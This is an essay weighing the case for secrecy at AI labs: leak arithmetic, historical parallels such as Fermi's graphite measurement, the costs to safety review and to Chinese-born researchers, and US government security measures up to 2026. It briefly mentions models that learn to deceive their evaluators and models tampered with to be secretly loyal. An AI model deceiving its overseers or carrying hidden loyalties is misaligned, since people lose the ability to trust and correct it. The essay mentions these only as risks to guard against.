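Suppose five American labs all know the same valuable method, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of losing it to China within two years. The chance that none of them loses it is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. If one lab cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, that chance rises only to 23 per cent. If all five do so, it rises to 77 per cent. Improving security at one lab therefore does little for the country unless the other labs that know the secret improve theirs too.

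Nuclear physicists faced the same problem in 1939, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked colleagues in several countries to hold back results on nuclear chain reactions. Under his plan, journals would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing it. American researchers withheld their papers and leading British physicists promised support, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published. The French doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and funding if they alone stayed silent. The published results led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

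A second attempt succeeded in 1940. A committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed American papers on fission and sent the sensitive ones only to selected researchers, with no government participation. So competitors can sometimes organise secrecy themselves. But the German invasion of France helped Breit's committee persuade people, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal's office, whereas AI labs have no common checkpoint.

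### When a slowdown pays

Aschenbrenner compared a case in which America keeps 90 per cent of its research speed as a lead with one in which it keeps none. A less extreme comparison shows which assumptions his argument depends on.

If locking down slows progress by 10 per cent, 2.4 months of progress are lost over 24 months. Suppose a Chinese rival would be 12 months behind at the end of that period without a leak, and 3 months behind with one. Preventing the leak would save 9 months of lead. On average, locking down then saves more time than it loses only if it lowers the chance of the leak by more than 2.4 ÷ 9, or about 27 percentage points. In the example of the five labs, a joint lock-down lowers it by 61 points, which is enough, but a lock-down by one lab lowers it by only 6.

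The answer changes if the rival can catch up in other ways, such as independent discovery, published papers or distillation. If these would leave it 6 months behind without a leak, and a leak would leave it 3 months behind, preventing the leak saves only 3 months. The lock-down then has to lower the chance of a leak by 80 percentage points. The table gives the required reduction for other cases, under the same assumption about where a leak leaves the rival.

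| Slowdown over 24 months | Rival 12 months behind without a leak | 8 months behind | 6 months behind | 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 points | 10 points | 16 points | 48 points |
| 5% | 13 points | 24 points | 40 points | Never pays |
| 10% | 27 points | 48 points | 80 points | Never pays |
| 25% | 67 points | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

Recent estimates mostly put China's lag at three to eight months. If secrets are already leaking, those estimates include the effect of the leaks, and nobody knows how long the lag would be without them. In that case, the short lag is weaker evidence against expensive secrecy than it seems.

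The calculation may also overstate the harm of slowing down. A rival that learns largely from American releases will slow down too when those releases come later. The calculation also treats every month of lead as equally valuable, whereas Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a month or two would be nearly useless for safety. If only a lead of at least six months is worth having, and a leak is otherwise certain, even a small chance of preventing the leak justifies a 10 per cent slowdown.

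Aschenbrenner uses the 10 per cent figure as an illustration, not a measurement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels of protection for secrets to impose a minimal burden, so those levels probably belong in the top row of the table. They expect the third level to restrict daily work noticeably. At the top two levels, they think protecting secrets would disrupt research more than protecting weights, because the restrictions have to cover conversations and documents as well as the one large file of weights.

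Aschenbrenner also replied to the objection about speed that he expected the government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thought labs would lose more time if they had to tighten security all at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this some support, since secure buildings, staff screening and checks on suppliers all take a long time to set up. They recommend preparing early so that the strictest measures remain an option, without claiming that labs will need them.

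### Fewer people checking the work

Niels Bohr insisted in 1939 that secrecy must never enter physics. Part of the traditional case for openness is that other scientists can find mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* scenario, applied this to AI in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argued that if a company developed AGI in secret, a small group of insiders would have to judge whether it was safe, without help from most of the world's experts.

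Some security measures would directly restrict what researchers can say. At RAND's fourth level for protecting secrets, a lab reviews its employees' publications and sets rules for their use of social media. A manager could use those powers to hide an embarrassing safety finding as easily as a training method. RAND's second level includes channels and protection for whistleblowers, but a whistleblower who cannot show evidence to outsiders depends on the company or the government to act.

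A lab can publish safety research while keeping its training methods secret, though the two sometimes overlap. For example, a paper on why a model learned to deceive its evaluators may need to describe how the lab rewarded it. A partial solution is to let trusted outsiders read papers that the public can't, as Breit's committee did. Labs could give independent testers similar access, although each additional reader could leak the secret.

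Secrecy may also give a few people a lot of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought warned that leaders with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power, particularly if few other people knew what it could do. But they also recommended strong information security, since a thief or a dishonest employee might tamper with a model to make it secretly loyal to someone. It is hard to keep a model's weights and the methods for building it secret while letting courts, legislators and outside experts learn what it can do and who controls it.

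### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

American AI depends heavily on people from China. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 per cent of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China and 37 per cent in the United States. MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at a leading conference, so the share inside the frontier labs may differ.

Suppose 1,000 employees have access to a lab's secrets, 380 of them are from China, and five are spies, as Dean's assumed rate implies. Even if all five spies were from China, the other 375 employees from China would be innocent. Excluding the whole group would remove more than a third of the employees with access, which would probably slow the lab by much more than 10 per cent. The lab would also still be exposed to anyone else a Chinese agency managed to bribe or blackmail.

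The Justice Department's China Initiative shows what can happen when the government concentrates on one country. In 2021 MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases and about 150 defendants. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted, though some of the others were in China and could not be brought to trial. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the other cases concerned academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or appointments, and several of those prosecutions collapsed. When the department ended the programme in February 2022, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no evidence that prejudice drove its decisions. But he acknowledged a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China more harshly.

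Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), they reported that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Any who moved to China would have taken their knowledge with them legally.

Labs can reduce this harm by monitoring everyone's behaviour instead of screening by nationality, as RAND's third level would allow. The strictest measures are harder to apply evenly. Travel limits and a duty to report foreign relationships affect people with family abroad most, and the government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. Aschenbrenner's plan to require clearances for all research staff would therefore exclude many foreign researchers unless the government changed its rules. Kannegieter's objection to excluding foreign researchers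 applies most strongly to this part of the plan.

### Does treating AI as a national secret start a race?

Some critics accept that labs need better security but object to Aschenbrenner's reason for it. They think that describing AI as a weapon the United States must build first encourages China to do the same, and so helps create the danger he warns about. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, the political scientist Nathan Sears studied how great powers had responded to threats such as nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that countries tended not to cooperate when they treated such a threat as a matter of national survival rather than a danger to humanity.

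Secrecy can add to the problem by making each side guess how far the other has got. In the late 1950s many American officials believed a "missile gap" favoured the Soviet Union, when the United States was ahead. A country that similarly overestimates a rival's AI may take risks to get ahead when it already leads. A government that has built secret projects to win may also find it hard to slow down and use its lead for safety, which Aschenbrenner hoped it would do.

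His case doesn't depend entirely on a race. A terrorist group or a small state could also steal a model's weights, and a lab that pauses to make its model safer gains little if a thief can run the same model without waiting. Two countries that agreed to limit AI would also need to protect their most dangerous models. These reasons support guarding weights more than they support guarding every training method. Inspectors checking an agreement to limit AI would need to know how much compute a lab is using and what its models can do, and they may be able to learn both without seeing the lab's algorithmic secrets.

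### The graphite story

Aschenbrenner's main historical example of successful secrecy is Enrico Fermi's unpublished measurement of graphite. Aschenbrenner thinks publishing it could have corrected the mistake by Walther Bothe that sent the German nuclear project towards heavy water. Weart, writing in 1976, thought that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Later research has undermined most of the story.

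A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Carbon absorbs few, but traces of boron in graphite absorb many. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculated the wartime measurements using modern data. The figures below are in millibarns, which measure how readily an atom absorbs neutrons, so lower is better.

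| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite from Siemens, measured by Bothe in 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| An ordinary American graphite, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purified American graphite used in the first reactor, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon, estimated by Bothe in 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |

Bothe was right about the graphite he had, although he was wrong about carbon in general. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could not multiply neutrons at all if its carbon had an absorption cross-section above 7.8 millibarns. Even the corrected figure for German graphite is only just below that limit.

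The Germans also found Bothe's mistake without Fermi's help. In April 1941, three months after the experiment, Wilhelm Hanle reported that the Siemens graphite contained boron. The historian Walker shows in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the army's weapons office took Hanle's result into account and still chose heavy water, because making large amounts of boron-free graphite looked too expensive. German-occupied Norway already had a heavy-water plant. Germany was also short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because its steel industry needed it. According to Walker, the story that Bothe's mistake was fatal came largely from Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, after the war.

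The Americans succeeded with graphite because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave its production the highest wartime priority. Fermi's secret figure from April 1940, 3.0 millibarns, was close to the true value for pure carbon. Park and colleagues think he reached it by mistake, because he had tested ordinary commercial graphite, which should have given more than 5 millibarns.

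Publishing Fermi's figure might still have encouraged the Germans to look harder for pure graphite before the army reviewed the project in February 1942, because it matched Heisenberg's own prediction. But secrecy may have misled the British as well as the Germans. Weart notes that British researchers also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and thinks Fermi's result could have changed their minds.

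The choice of heavy water did not doom the German bomb on its own either. The army decided not to expand the project to an industrial scale because it did not expect results in time to affect the war. In a later summary for the Deutsches Museum, Walker judges the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942, when the Americans began investing on a much larger scale. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the German failure.

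The example therefore gives Aschenbrenner's argument little support. A secret helps a rival most when the rival has everything else it needs, and Germany lacked clean coke, money and time. Leading Chinese AI companies could use an American training method much more easily than Germany could have used Fermi's measurement, but they are also better able to discover the method themselves.

### Can labs keep out a state on their own?

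The unnamed security expert Aschenbrenner relied on believed that only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of AGI weights being stolen to below 10 percent. The government can vet people more deeply than an employer can, imprison those who leak secrets and guard data centres with armed forces. It also has the NSA, whose staff know how states attack because they carry out such attacks themselves.

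RAND's researchers make a weaker claim, that some measures at their top two levels might require government help. No public test has shown how much protection a lab could achieve alone. But the government can sometimes read a foreign agency's communications to learn which lab employees that agency is trying to recruit, which a lab cannot do itself.

Government involvement does not guarantee security. China stole the government's personnel files, and in November 2026 Nextgov reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Moving secrets into government offices would also give more people access to them. The strongest case is for the government to provide help that only it can, such as warnings based on intelligence, rather than to manage everything a lab does.

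In 2025 an opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposed ways for the government to help AI labs without taking them over. Officials would learn what the labs' unreleased models could do, so that the American government knew at least as much about them as Chinese hackers did. Intelligence agencies would warn labs about attacks, and security agencies would publish detailed voluntary guidelines. One agency would take responsibility for the sector, and companies would share information about threats through a common centre.

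### What Washington has offered

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023. In April 2024, before Aschenbrenner's essay, it joined other agencies in publishing *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations to protect model weights, restrict access and check their systems for weaknesses. It published guidance on protecting training data in May 2025, but labs are not required to follow either document.

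President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 made it government policy to protect American AI companies' intellectual property from foreign spies. Its orders applied to government agencies, not to labs. Officials had 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities so that agencies would detect such threats better, and 180 days to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreigners could most plausibly attack. Both deadlines fell after Biden left office.

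In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to help leading developers defend themselves against hackers and insiders. It also called for a centre where companies could share information about threats, and for new standards for high-security AI data centres.

Congress has acted mainly through defence policy. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys, covering risks such as insiders and theft. The framework could bind labs as contractors, but it would not automatically cover their commercial research. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in the House in June 2025, would have the NSA's centre write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from foreign states. The centre would also consider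 which levels of protection need substantial government involvement, the question Aschenbrenner raised.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order's stated aims also include protecting American intellectual property from adversaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). But testing a model's hacking abilities doesn't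 measure how easily someone could steal it.

Participation is officially voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause that bars reading the order as creating a compulsory licensing system. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

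| Type of help | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for securing AI systems and data | NSA and other agencies, 2024 and 2025 | Published advice |
| Intelligence about threats to AI companies | Memorandum of 2024, Action Plan of 2025 | In practice by the NSA's account, details secret |
| Centre for sharing information between companies | Action Plan of 2025 | Government plan |
| Standards for high-security data centres | Action Plan of 2025 | Government plan |
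| Security rules for AI the Pentagon buys | Defence act for 2026 | Law ordering officials to write a framework |
| Tests of models before release | Executive order of 2026 | In practice, officially voluntary |

As far as the public record shows, no one has adopted Aschenbrenner's most demanding proposals, such as security clearances for all research staff and data centres guarded like military bases.

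### The encryption request of 2026

The government's closest known involvement with lab secrets concerned encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

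The NSA disputes part of this account. On 8 December it said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping the companies protect themselves, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The agency also said foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies, as Lotz (2026) reports in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. This is a direct official statement that spies are trying, but it does not show that they have succeeded.

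If VandeHei's account is right, poor security can slow research. A lab that cannot protect a dangerous result may have to stop working on it, a bigger setback than the 10 per cent slowdown Aschenbrenner had in mind. But the episode also shows the limits of secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. If two American labs could do so, a Chinese lab with enough compute might do the same without stealing anything.

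Keeping the matter quiet delayed the warning to everyone who relies on that encryption. The private talks began in the summer, but the NSA warned the public only in December. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, so the delay may have done little harm. However, replacing old encryption takes time, and organisations lost several months in which they could have started.

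VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, a nominally voluntary programme has become partly compulsory. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether officials are making sound decisions or applying the same rules to every company.
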